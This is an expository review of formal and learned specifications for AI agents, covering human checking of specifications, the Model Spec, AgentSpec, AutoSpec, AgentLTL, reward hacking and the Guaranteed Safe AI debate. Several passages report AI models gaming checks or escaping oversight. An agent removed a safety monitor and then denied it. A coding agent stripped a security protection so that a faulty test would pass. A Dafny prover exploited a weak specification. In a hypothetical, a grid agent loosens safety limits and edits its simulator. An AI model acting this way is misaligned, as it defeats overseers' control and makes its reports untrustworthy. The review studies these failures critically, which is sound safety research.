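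Errors at these rates can make the sorting almost useless. Of the 85 conditions for the stack, 30 (35 percent) were incorrect. At the undergraduates' average error rates, a student would keep about 41 correct conditions and 18 incorrect ones, so 30 percent of the remaining list would still be wrong. Graduate students did better with the matrix program, where their average error rates would reduce the share of incorrect conditions from 18 percent to about 7 percent. These figures are rough because only three to seven students in each group worked on any one program.

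Staats and colleagues couldn't explain why the students made so many errors. Program size, grades, experience and the complexity of the condition had no clear effect. The students who did best overall were usually the ones who got the difficult conditions right, so the errors weren't merely random. As in the capture-the-flag experiment, people were better at recognizing correct statements than at rejecting incorrect ones. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed the LTL data and found that people had more trouble when a trace violated a formula than when it satisfied one. These results make an approval bias plausible, although Hurley and colleagues didn't find one.

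An earlier MIT study, Nimmer's *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that imprecise suggestions did not hinder people who had a static checker to help evaluate them. According to Staats and colleagues, the 33 participants were mostly graduate students, who used ESC/Java to verify small programs. Daikon's suggestions made them more likely to succeed on two of the three programs, and they usually found it easy to remove the incorrect suggestions.

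The two results are compatible. ESC/Java reported which conditions it couldn't confirm, so the MIT participants knew where to look, whereas the Korean students had to find counterexamples in their heads. Staats and colleagues had hoped to use a checker to establish which conditions were correct, but none of the roughly ten tools they tried worked for their programs, so they relied on extensive random tests and their own inspection.

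People should use a checker when one is available, but they still have to notice when a condition it confirms describes a bug in the code.

### Judging concrete cases

People could instead judge examples of what a program should do. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system built on this idea. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time and asks whether that test is correct. It then discards every candidate whose behavior is inconsistent with the answer.

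TiCoder picks the tests that divide the candidates most evenly. A test's score is the smaller of the number of candidates that pass it and the number that fail it, divided by the larger. If three of six candidates pass a test and three fail, the test scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. If all six pass, the test scores 0.

Fifteen programmers tried the system. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. Each completed three short Python tasks. Every task came with four faulty programs that GPT-3.5 had written and one correct program from the benchmark that supplied the task. The participants had to pick out the correct program, or say that the assistant hadn't shown it. They did one task with each of three assistants:

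| Assistant | Correct answers | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| Asked whether two tests were right, then removed programs | 84% | 28 |
| Asked for the output of two tests, then removed programs | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64 percent was not. Each percentage is based on only about 15 answers, so one answer changes it by about 7 percentage points. Part of the benefit came from having fewer programs left to read, typically three or four instead of five. It is therefore unclear how much the tests improved people's understanding of the task.

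One task shows why supplying an output was harder than approving one. The program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this answer agreed that it was right, but when the answer was hidden, half of the participants wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, people might not have caught the error. In another task, though, everyone rejected both proposed answers, which were wrong. One was that "Hello_world" consists of two lowercase words.

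TiCoder treats every answer as correct, so if the user misjudges one test, it discards every program that behaves correctly on that test, including the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip tests they are unsure about.

They also simulated a perfect user by taking the answers from a correct program. On one set of short Python problems, GPT-4's first choice was right 67 percent of the time without TiCoder, 82 percent after one question and 84 percent after five. Real users make mistakes, so the 82 and 84 percent figures are upper limits.

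### Examples compared with formulas

Judging examples is probably easier than reading formulas. In the LTL study, about 12 percent of students' 2021 answers about particular traces (64 of 513) showed an identifiable misreading, compared with error rates of 23 percent for putting formulas into English and 47 percent for writing them. But the trace questions were yes-or-no, which makes them easier to get right by luck. The TiCoder experiment is also inconclusive, because its participants read code, not specifications. A direct test would have some people read a formula and others judge examples of the same rule, then compare how often each group caught a fault.

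Who chooses the examples probably matters a lot. Hurley's participants drew their own, and many drew paths from which they learned little. TiCoder chooses examples on which the candidates disagree, as Roy and Huang's learner does for LTL. The owner of the file-deleting agent could judge such an example, like "approve, delete, delete", without knowing any logic.

This method doesn't check anything the candidate rules have in common. If every candidate treats an approval from March as covering a new file with the same name in June, no trace about the two files will distinguish the candidates, so the software has no reason to ask about one. The same is true if none of the candidates counts overwriting a file as deletion. People trying to break the rule could find examples that expose such gaps, as hacks do on Codeforces, but only if somebody thinks of the situation.

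The person also has to know the right answer. Fakhoury and colleagues mention a program that finds the hundredth prime number, where few users could tell whether a proposed output is correct. This problem is harder for rules about an AI system's effects on people. The owner of a computer can usually say whether a deletion was acceptable, but someone who reads a chatbot's medical advice may have no way of knowing whether it would harm the patient.

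## Trials of written and learned rules on AI agents

AI companies mostly describe how their models should behave in long documents written in ordinary language. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it "our formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means only "official". The Model Spec is prose that a model has to interpret, so it belongs at Level 2 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues.

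Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents. They have little independent guidance on how to write them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

### From detailed guidance to judgment

An earlier version of the Model Spec, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had sections on conversational style and on details such as when to use bullet points. In October 2026, OpenAI retired most of this guidance and organized the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people decide things for themselves, and taking care in its work. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because models now take more consequential actions and therefore need to "exercise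 good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

Formal specifications have the same problem with unforeseen situations, as the spacecraft records showed. The Model Spec's remedy is to have the model work out what people would want, since a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that acknowledges the danger in this remedy, which is that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI's compromise is that the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the choice to the user.

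The formula ¬delete W approve let the file-deleting agent delete the family photographs after its owner had approved only the deletion of a log file. A model that followed the Model Spec would treat the approval as covering only the log file, or would ask the owner. The new text also includes a note against getting around a prohibition indirectly, which would plausibly rule out overwriting the photographs even though nobody has defined deletion.

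However, a verifier can't check any of this, because the text has no exact meaning. Dantas and colleagues make the same objection to Constitutional AI, a training method that uses 58 written principles. The principles may conflict, and no one can prove that the model complies with any of them. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's five values often conflict too, and complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples don't help with hard cases, just as a trace consistent with every candidate rule doesn't help a learner choose among the rules.

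Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's new rulebook similar to the old one in practice, and still a set of rules about actions compared with the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which emphasizes character. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

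OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec and is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin adds that a week before the revision, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This confirms that the models fall short, but doesn't show how often.

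### Handwritten rules that software enforces

Developers can also put formal rules outside the model, in software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that run code, and all hazardous actions by agents that control robots. Checking a rule takes milliseconds.

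Another system, Agent-C, enforces rules about the order of actions. As the language model generates each command, Agent-C allows only output that satisfies the rules. In tests covering retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent. Its task completion score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because the model produced a permitted alternative instead of just being blocked.

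However, blocking individual unsafe actions did not get most tasks done both safely and correctly in the one study in the review that measured this. The results also depend on someone writing suitable rules for the setting, and rules can become outdated as developers give an agent new tools.

### Correcting an expert's rules with labeled traces

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, present a system that starts from an expert's AgentSpec rules and edits them automatically. The rules consist of predicates, which are small programs that return true or false for a single event in a trace. For example, the rule

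destructive(e) ∧ ¬temporary_file(e)

flags an event e that destroys data, unless it affects only a temporary file. A trace counts as unsafe if any rule flags any of its events.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces and a first rule that flags every network call. It works as follows:

1. People label each trace as safe or unsafe. They don't have to identify the action that made it unsafe.
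2. AutoSpec applies the current rules to the traces and collects the mistakes. These are false positives (safe traces that the rules flag) and false negatives (unsafe traces that they miss). Here, the rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program for installing software.
3. A solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that separates the missed unsafe traces from the false alarms. It uses inductive logic programming, a method for learning logical rules from examples. In this case, the useful predicate is whether the script is using a package manager.
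4. AutoSpec turns the useful predicates into candidate edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, remove one, add an exception or create a new rule. Here, it adds an exception for package managers.
5. AutoSpec scores every candidate on all the labeled traces. If the best one improves on the current rules, it replaces them and the process repeats. Otherwise the process stops.

In the second round, AutoSpec finds an unsafe script that sends credentials to an external host by a route that the network-call predicate doesn't detect. AutoSpec adds a rule that flags scripts that both read credentials and contact an external host.

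The solver can only combine predicates that people have already written. Each predicate applies to one event, though it may look back at earlier ones, and there are no temporal operators. To learn the owner's rule about deletion, AutoSpec would need a predicate such as "the owner has approved deleting this file". Whoever wrote that predicate would have to decide what each approval covers.

People therefore supplied most of what the system needed: the starting rules, the labels for all 291 traces, and between 16 and 24 predicates for each of the two domains. Ma and colleagues expect that in everyday use the labels could come from users who approve or reject an agent's actions. This would take little extra work, but a user who clicks "approve" out of habit would label unsafe actions as safe.

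### AutoSpec's scores and the data behind them

The experiments covered 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. Ma and colleagues measure the rules by their F1 score, which combines precision, the fraction of flagged traces that are really unsafe, with recall, the fraction of unsafe traces that the rules flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

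F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A rule that flags every trace has perfect recall, but if half the traces are safe, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

| Domain | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Expert's rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Running code | Language model with ten labeled examples | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
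| Running code | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Household robots | Expert's rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Household robots | Language model with ten labeled examples | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| Household robots | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The expert's rules for code raised many false alarms, and the rules for robots missed two thirds of the unsafe traces. These were AgentSpec rules too, so AgentSpec's perfect result with robots evidently doesn't hold for every set of tasks.

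AutoSpec's scores of 0.98 and 0.93 probably measure how well its rules fit the traces it used to edit them. Ma and colleagues describe the scores in the table as coming from test traces that AutoSpec hadn't used for editing, but their numbers don't fit this description. The expert's robot rules missed 35 unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.327, which implies that the test contained 52 unsafe traces, as many as the entire robot dataset. AutoSpec's F1 scores are also identical to those it reached on the traces it used for editing. For code, the other methods' results imply a test with 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's imply 48.

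Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which AutoSpec learned from a random 70 percent of the traces in each domain, and Ma and colleagues tested the learned rules on the other 30 percent. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. These are still good scores, but the robot test had only about 30 traces, so one more mistake would have changed its score by a few points.

Even this was a fairly easy test. The unsafe code traces came from 25 categories of risk, with at most four traces per category, so nearly every unsafe trace in the test probably had a close match in the training data. A language model wrote the safe code traces, following instructions to imitate the unsafe ones without triggering the security predicates. Because the rules are built from those predicates, this made safe and unsafe traces easier to separate, although the instructions didn't fully work, since the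 expert's rules still raised 31 false alarms. The code traces were also very short, averaging 1.4 events, so they hardly tested rules about sequences of events.

Ten practitioners rated how easy the decisions were to understand. They gave AutoSpec's rules 4.97 out of 5 and the language model's explanations 3.45, although they saw the correct label next to each decision. The rules seemed clear to them, but people also misjudge temporal logic formulas that they find clear. A harder test would have asked the practitioners to find a faulty rule.

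### Specifications as training rewards

A formal specification can also help train a model. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses an extension of LTL that can state one rule that covers every item in a trace, such as every file an agent opens. A single formula, "for every file f, ¬delete(f) W approve(f)", would replace the owner's separate formulas for each file.

Each constraint has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is

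1 − (total weight of the violated constraints / total weight of all constraints)

If three constraints have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an agent that violates only the second scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A score between 0 and 1 is more useful for training than a pass or fail, because the model gets credit for partial improvement.

Elkoussy and Perez generated the constraints in their experiments from a correct run of each task, produced by an ordinary Python program. The constraints cover which tools the agent calls, in what order, how often and with what inputs. In one task, the agent gets a list of numbers from tool A, sends the even ones to tool B and the odd ones to tool C, and combines the results with tool D.

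This is quick, but it works only if someone can already program the correct procedure. A single run also doesn't show which of its features matter. The order in which an agent processes two numbers may be essential or an accident of how someone wrote the program. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the right answer 94 percent of the time but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of calls. Elkoussy and Perez regard runs with the right answer but the wrong order as failures to follow the procedure, which is reasonable for tasks like medical safety checks. With arithmetic tools, some of the constraints may have been too strict.

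They first used the constraints to block calls while an agent was running. One version blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it, which improved compliance for five of seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst option for four of the seven because it left them no chance to recover. Neither version can enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, since an unfinished run might still satisfy it.

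Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 tasks based on 15 patterns. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and training made the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Compliance counted for half of the reward, a correct answer for a quarter, and similarity to the correct run for the remaining quarter.

They then tested the model on tasks it hadn't practiced:

| Test tasks | Correct answers | Compliance score |
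|---|---|---|
| 39 tasks from two patterns left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| 39 tasks with familiar patterns but new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark of 360 longer tasks | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The main result, in the first row, is a gain of about 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance. The accuracy gain amounts to 18 correct answers out of 39 tasks instead of 3. On the full benchmark, the model also averaged 9 tool calls instead of 50. It still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branching.

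The improvement extended to new patterns and new tool names, so the model apparently learned something general about following procedures. But half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to the correct run, so these results don't isolate the effect of the formulas. The experiment also used only one small model and artificial arithmetic tools.

### A rule that refusals satisfy

A reward based on a weak specification could teach a model to exploit the weakness. Another experiment by Elkoussy and Perez shows how this might happen, although they prompted the models rather than training them on the rule.

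Three models had to say where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code, whose files they could list and read. The rule required every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in something the model had looked up. This is a sensible way to catch a model that answers from memory or makes up a file name.

However, an answer that contains no names, paths or numbers, such as "I can't answer that," automatically satisfies the rule. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 percent, but the share that both satisfied it and were correct rose only from 0 to 3.4 percent. Most of the two larger models' improvement in satisfying the rule came from refusals.

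The rule may be too weak in other ways. Across all three models, 20.9 percent of answers satisfied it, but a separate language model that read the traces rated only 6.4 percent of all answers as fully supported by the evidence. A name can appear in a file the answering model read even if the file does not support the answer's claim about it.

If this rule were the only reward, a model could get the maximum reward by refusing every question. Adding a reward for correct answers, as in the arithmetic experiment, would remove most of that incentive. But someone would have to know the correct answers, and in many cases where a specification would be most useful, nobody does. Elkoussy and Perez say they did not study how mistakes in the constraints affect training, and that in real use experts in each field would have to write them.

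### A systematic review of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in late May 2026 for studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents. They screened 71 records, read 47 in full and included 38. They rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a system from medicine that grades evidence as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Each rating started at High and dropped one level for each of these four problems that applied: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, a narrow or artificial setting, and too little data.

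Seven of the nine claims ended with a rating of Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the claim that software can enforce temporal rules perfectly in restricted settings, which rests on the AgentSpec and Agent-C studies, and the figures for translation into a planning language. No claim kept its High rating. The two claims rated Moderate were that no agent scored above 60 percent on a broad safety benchmark and that language models nearly always write valid LTL formulas.

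These ratings are, if anything, generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues suggest that stricter readers lower each rating by a level. A low rating doesn't mean that a claim is false, but most of the claims depend on one or two studies that nobody has repeated.

One person did the original screening for the review. Three of its authors later repeated the search and screened 37 records. They mostly agreed with each other, but they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed and judged three of the included studies to be outside its scope. Those three are about translating English into temporal logic in general, so part of the review's evidence on writing formulas for agents comes from studies that weren't about agents.

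Only eight of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed were mainly about specification. They list inferring LTL formulas from labeled traces of agents as an open problem, along with extracting rules from regulations and building shared libraries of rules. The closest work in their review is LogicGuard, in which one language model studies complete runs of an agent and proposes LTL constraints, which the agent receives in English. LogicGuard outperformed two earlier systems at finding diamonds in Minecraft. This suggests that the constraints helped with the task, but not that they would match an owner's rules about what an agent may do.

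Another system in the review, ProbGuard, learns from traces how an agent tends to behave and estimates the probability that it will reach an unsafe state. It reduced household agents' unsafe behavior by 65 percent while they still completed about 80 percent of their tasks. In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework's terms, ProbGuard learns part of a world model, but someone still has to specify which states are unsafe.

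AutoSpec, which appeared just after the review's search, addresses part of the open problem by learning from labeled agent traces. But it edits rules that experts have already written, and its rules have no temporal operators. Learning a formula like ¬delete W approve would require longer traces, with labels for revealing cases such as "approve, delete, delete". Companies that use agents are accumulating plenty of traces, but people who know which deletions they meant to allow still have to label them.

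## Whether learned specifications solve the alignment problem or move it

The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A verified system still has this problem wherever its specification departs from what people want, and a learned specification can do so as easily as a handwritten one. Dai and colleagues write that translating requests into logic automatically "only relocates the trust problem", because the user must trust the formula instead of the code. Moving the problem can still be progress if it becomes easier to handle.

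### Where the difficulty goes

Learning a specification from behavior moves the difficulty into choosing the examples. Recorded behavior fits many rules and reward functions, as Gold's theorem and the work on inverse reinforcement learning show. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this about reward learning. They add that many reward-learning algorithms are highly sensitive to the assumptions they make about the data, and that people typically can't interpret the learned reward. They think reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications.

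The ambiguity does less damage than it might seem to, because writing a safety rule takes less information than fully describing someone's preferences. The same rule protects the family photographs whether the owner of the file-deleting agent keeps them out of love, habit or laziness. Ambiguity is harmful when it leaves unclear what the agent may do, such as whether one approval covers two deletions, but a learner can ask the owner about that.

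Mistakes in the examples also cause trouble. One reckless drive lowered the learned safety distance from 3.6 meters to 1.2. But a driver who reads "always at least 1.2 meters" will probably find it odd, and an engineer can look up which recording produced the number. If a neural network had learned a reward from the same drives, the reckless one would have slightly changed many internal weights, and nobody could find the mistake by reading them. Reading the formula doesn't help when everyone who labels the data shares a misconception, because the formula will look right to all of them.

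Learning specifications from English requires trusting the model that translates them, especially if developers train it to write specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for conditions such as "ensures true", which every program satisfies. Otherwise, the model might learn to write empty conditions, because one that passes the verifier could earn more reward than a meaningful condition that fails. This filter catches obvious cases, but many weak specifications are harder to detect.

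Developers who can't define "harm" can let a neural network decide what counts, as at Level 4, but this puts the vaguest part of the specification back inside a system that nobody can read. The network does have only one narrow job, and developers can test or replace it separately. This helps with "pedestrian", since people nearly always agree on what a pedestrian is. But they disagree about harm, so testing the network can show whose judgment it imitates, not whether that judgment is right.

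### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to fail once they become targets, goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. A specification is a measure of acceptable behavior, and it can be accurate for ordinary behavior but inaccurate for behavior optimized to satisfy it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to strong optimization, which pushes a system toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial signs of quality can determine the scores of those outputs.

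*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that shows the typical pattern. As they optimized an AI system harder against a learned reward, its score on that reward kept rising, while its true performance peaked and then fell. The "true" performance was scored by a fixed model that stood in for human judges, so the experiment doesn't show when the performance of real systems would peak.

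The closest evidence about formal specifications comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), in which a language model was trained to write Dafny programs and rewarded when the verifier accepted them. The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. But in one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the program called it. That program was correct, but the model had learned little by writing it. Tan inspected the logged solutions to only five tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

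Tan then had another language model rate how difficult each task was, how closely its specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Of 2,334 tasks in a larger collection, 1,149 passed this filter. In a new training run on the filtered tasks, the reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097, whereas the earlier run had peaked at 0.581. Part of the drop must come from the filter removing easy tasks. The repair also depended on a language model's judgment of which specifications were faithful.

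In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, the pressure to optimize stops once a system fully satisfies its specification. Tan's cowbell program shows why this isn't enough. Returning 0 fully satisfied the specification "at least 0", but it was also the easiest way to satisfy it.

When a rule only forbids things, the pressure to find gaps in it comes from the agent's task. Suppose the owner asks the agent to free up disk space under the rule ¬delete W approve. The photographs take up the most space, and overwriting them with empty files frees that space without triggering a *delete* event. An agent with a different task would have little reason to find this gap.

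Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this worry into a theorem. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if its expected value to the designer falls below a threshold V, which is at most the value that the best policy chosen without any knowledge would achieve. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless, but it is safe because it is incompetent. To keep a highly capable agent above the threshold, the score must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

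(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is roughly the value of an agent that maximizes an unrelated score, with an allowance for how much that value varies. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages.

The formula can give a small number. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a million, it gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach impractical amounts by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions because most turn out to be unattainable. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between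 groups. Human rules generalize much more widely than this. The theorem is about scores for outcomes, so it doesn't directly cover rules about actions, such as the deletion rule.

Its practical lesson is more convincing than its numbers. In one hypothetical case, a coding agent for an energy grid is rewarded for reducing outages, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator that tests its code. The designer could forbid either trick after learning of it, but couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

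### Reading, comparing and correcting formulas

Anyone who reads the cowbell specification can see its fault, because "at least 0" has nothing to do with packing cowbells. If a reward network had the same fault, there would be no line where a reader could find it. People can also correct one clause of a formula without changing the rest. But in the studies of people checking specifications, readers often overlooked what a formula allowed, so readability helps most when software directs the reader to the right place.

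Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticize them and produce cases where two candidates differ. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for coding tasks, which usually come with an English description and a set of tests. The tests sometimes contradict the description, and coding agents often respond by cheating. In one case, an agent removed a security protection it had been told to keep, because a faulty test would otherwise have failed.

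SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before the agent starts work. One AI agent writes a Lean specification from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two versions. Lean then checks whether the specified behavior fails any of the tests.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. SpecGuard, using GPT-5.6 Sol, proved a conflict in 51.1 percent of them. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 percent, compared with 39.8 percent when they asked the model directly for its judgment. SpecGuard also gave no verdict more often (34.9 percent of the time) and raised more false alarms on uncorrupted tasks (6.0 percent, against 2.3 percent for the model alone).

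These proofs show only that the two formal versions conflict. When Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of them by hand, they judged 52 faithful to the original task. The other eight are valid proofs about the wrong statements. The same model also played all three roles in each run, so a misreading could affect both formal versions and hide a real conflict.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the difficulty of specification isn't unique to their framework, since most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification or at least a formal statement of what to optimize. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers reward learning because specification is difficult, but it doesn't show that formalizing a rule is worth the effort. Developers can train a chatbot on people's judgments of harm without defining harm, and the chatbot may behave well most of the time, but formally verifying that it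 avoids harm requires a definition from the start.

### Rules that exclude only some harms

A specification can be useful without covering everything people want, and it can be made deliberately too strict so that whatever it allows is acceptable. For example, the owner could let the agent change files only in one folder that contains nothing valuable. The photographs would then be safe regardless of whether overwriting counts as deletion or what an approval in March covers, but the agent could no longer help with them.

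Dalrymple and colleagues list several modest goals of this kind, none of which needs a general definition of harm. They include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens.

Seshia and colleagues recommend stating requirements for the whole system, which can also avoid a hard definition. Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 meters per second squared. It covers 10 meters before braking and 40 while braking, so its vision system has to report any obstacle, whatever it is, at least 50 meters ahead. But the car may then also brake for a plastic bag. This approach works less well for a chatbot, because the whole system would include the person reading its advice and whatever that person does next.

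A backup controller can make the requirement even simpler. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one takes over if necessary. The verifier only has to show that the advanced controller never takes the system beyond the point where the backup can recover it. Someone still has to specify which states count as safe, but not the best action in each one.

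### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Ammann's article answers several critics, chiefly Andrew Dickson, who argues that formal guarantees apply to simplified models, not to the world. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs wouldn't make the onboard software fail, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

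Ammann agrees that guarantees are about models, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers can also monitor the running system and switch to a backup if it departs from the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, comments that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if you really had a guarantee. That is too strong, since a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful when monitoring checks them. But his comment is a good argument against calling the result "guaranteed safe".

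DNA synthesis shows how much the dispute depends on the choice of specification. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a synthesis machine safe, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann would instead block a sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full plan is beyond current abilities. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, has a simpler proposal, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and engineers would prove that the machine can't make anything else.

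Omohundro's proposal explicitly moves the problem. The proof doesn't show that the listed sequences are safe, so the board still has to judge that. The proof does give the board control over what the machine makes, which is useful if the board judges well.

Defenders of formal methods also answer Dickson by pointing to bridges, which engineers build safely by following explicit rules. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. But the rules are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A saboteur could look for a design that follows every rule and still collapses, and a powerful optimizer with a different goal might find such a design without intending harm.

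Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications, where many of the greatest difficulties arise. Results from 2026 support this. AI has proved famous conjectures, while even the best model tested by Agarwal and colleagues failed to specify about a fifth of well-defined programming problems. But the model did specify the other four fifths, which supports Ammann's hope that AI can draft specifications and point out their surprising consequences while people check them.

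Ammann thinks the approach fits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. Another reader asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, which Ammann had named as one of the dangers the approach should address. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the proposals "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. One defender replied that the paper was less than a year old. The trials on AI agents since then have tested much simpler rules than the paper envisages.

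### An error calculation

If a verified system does something its owner didn't want, at least one of three things has gone wrong. The specification allowed the behavior, the world model was wrong, or the proof was invalid. Let s, w and q be the probabilities of these errors over some period of use. Then

P(violation of intent) ≤ s + w + q

This holds even if the errors are related. Suppose s is 5 percent, w is 1 percent and q is 0.01 percent, so the bound is 6.01 percent. Perfect proofs would lower it only to 6 percent, while halving the specification error would lower it to 3.51 percent.

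The owner could also require the system to satisfy a second specification from a different source. A violation would then get through only if both specifications allowed it. If each allows one 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both do so only 0.25 percent of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning for backup components, such as a car's camera and radar. The gain shrinks if the two specifications tend to share errors:

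| Chance that the second specification also allows a violation that the first allows | Chance that both allow one | Bound on violations of intent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.25% | 1.26% |
| 20% | 1% | 2.01% |
| 60% | 3% | 4.01% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 5.51% |

Requiring an action to satisfy both specifications rules out any acceptable action that either one rejects. If each wrongly rejects 4 percent of acceptable actions, together they could reject up to 8 percent.

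Language models share errors often enough for the lower rows to be realistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

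Choosing models from different companies may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among models with the same developer or architecture, and among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others in how much error they shared. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

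Learning specifications from different kinds of evidence probably makes them more independent than learning them with different models. One specification might come from the owner's written instructions and another from the owner's verdicts on examples. Their errors would then have different causes, such as a misread sentence in the first and a mistaken click in the second. But if the owner has never thought about overwriting, both specifications may omit it.

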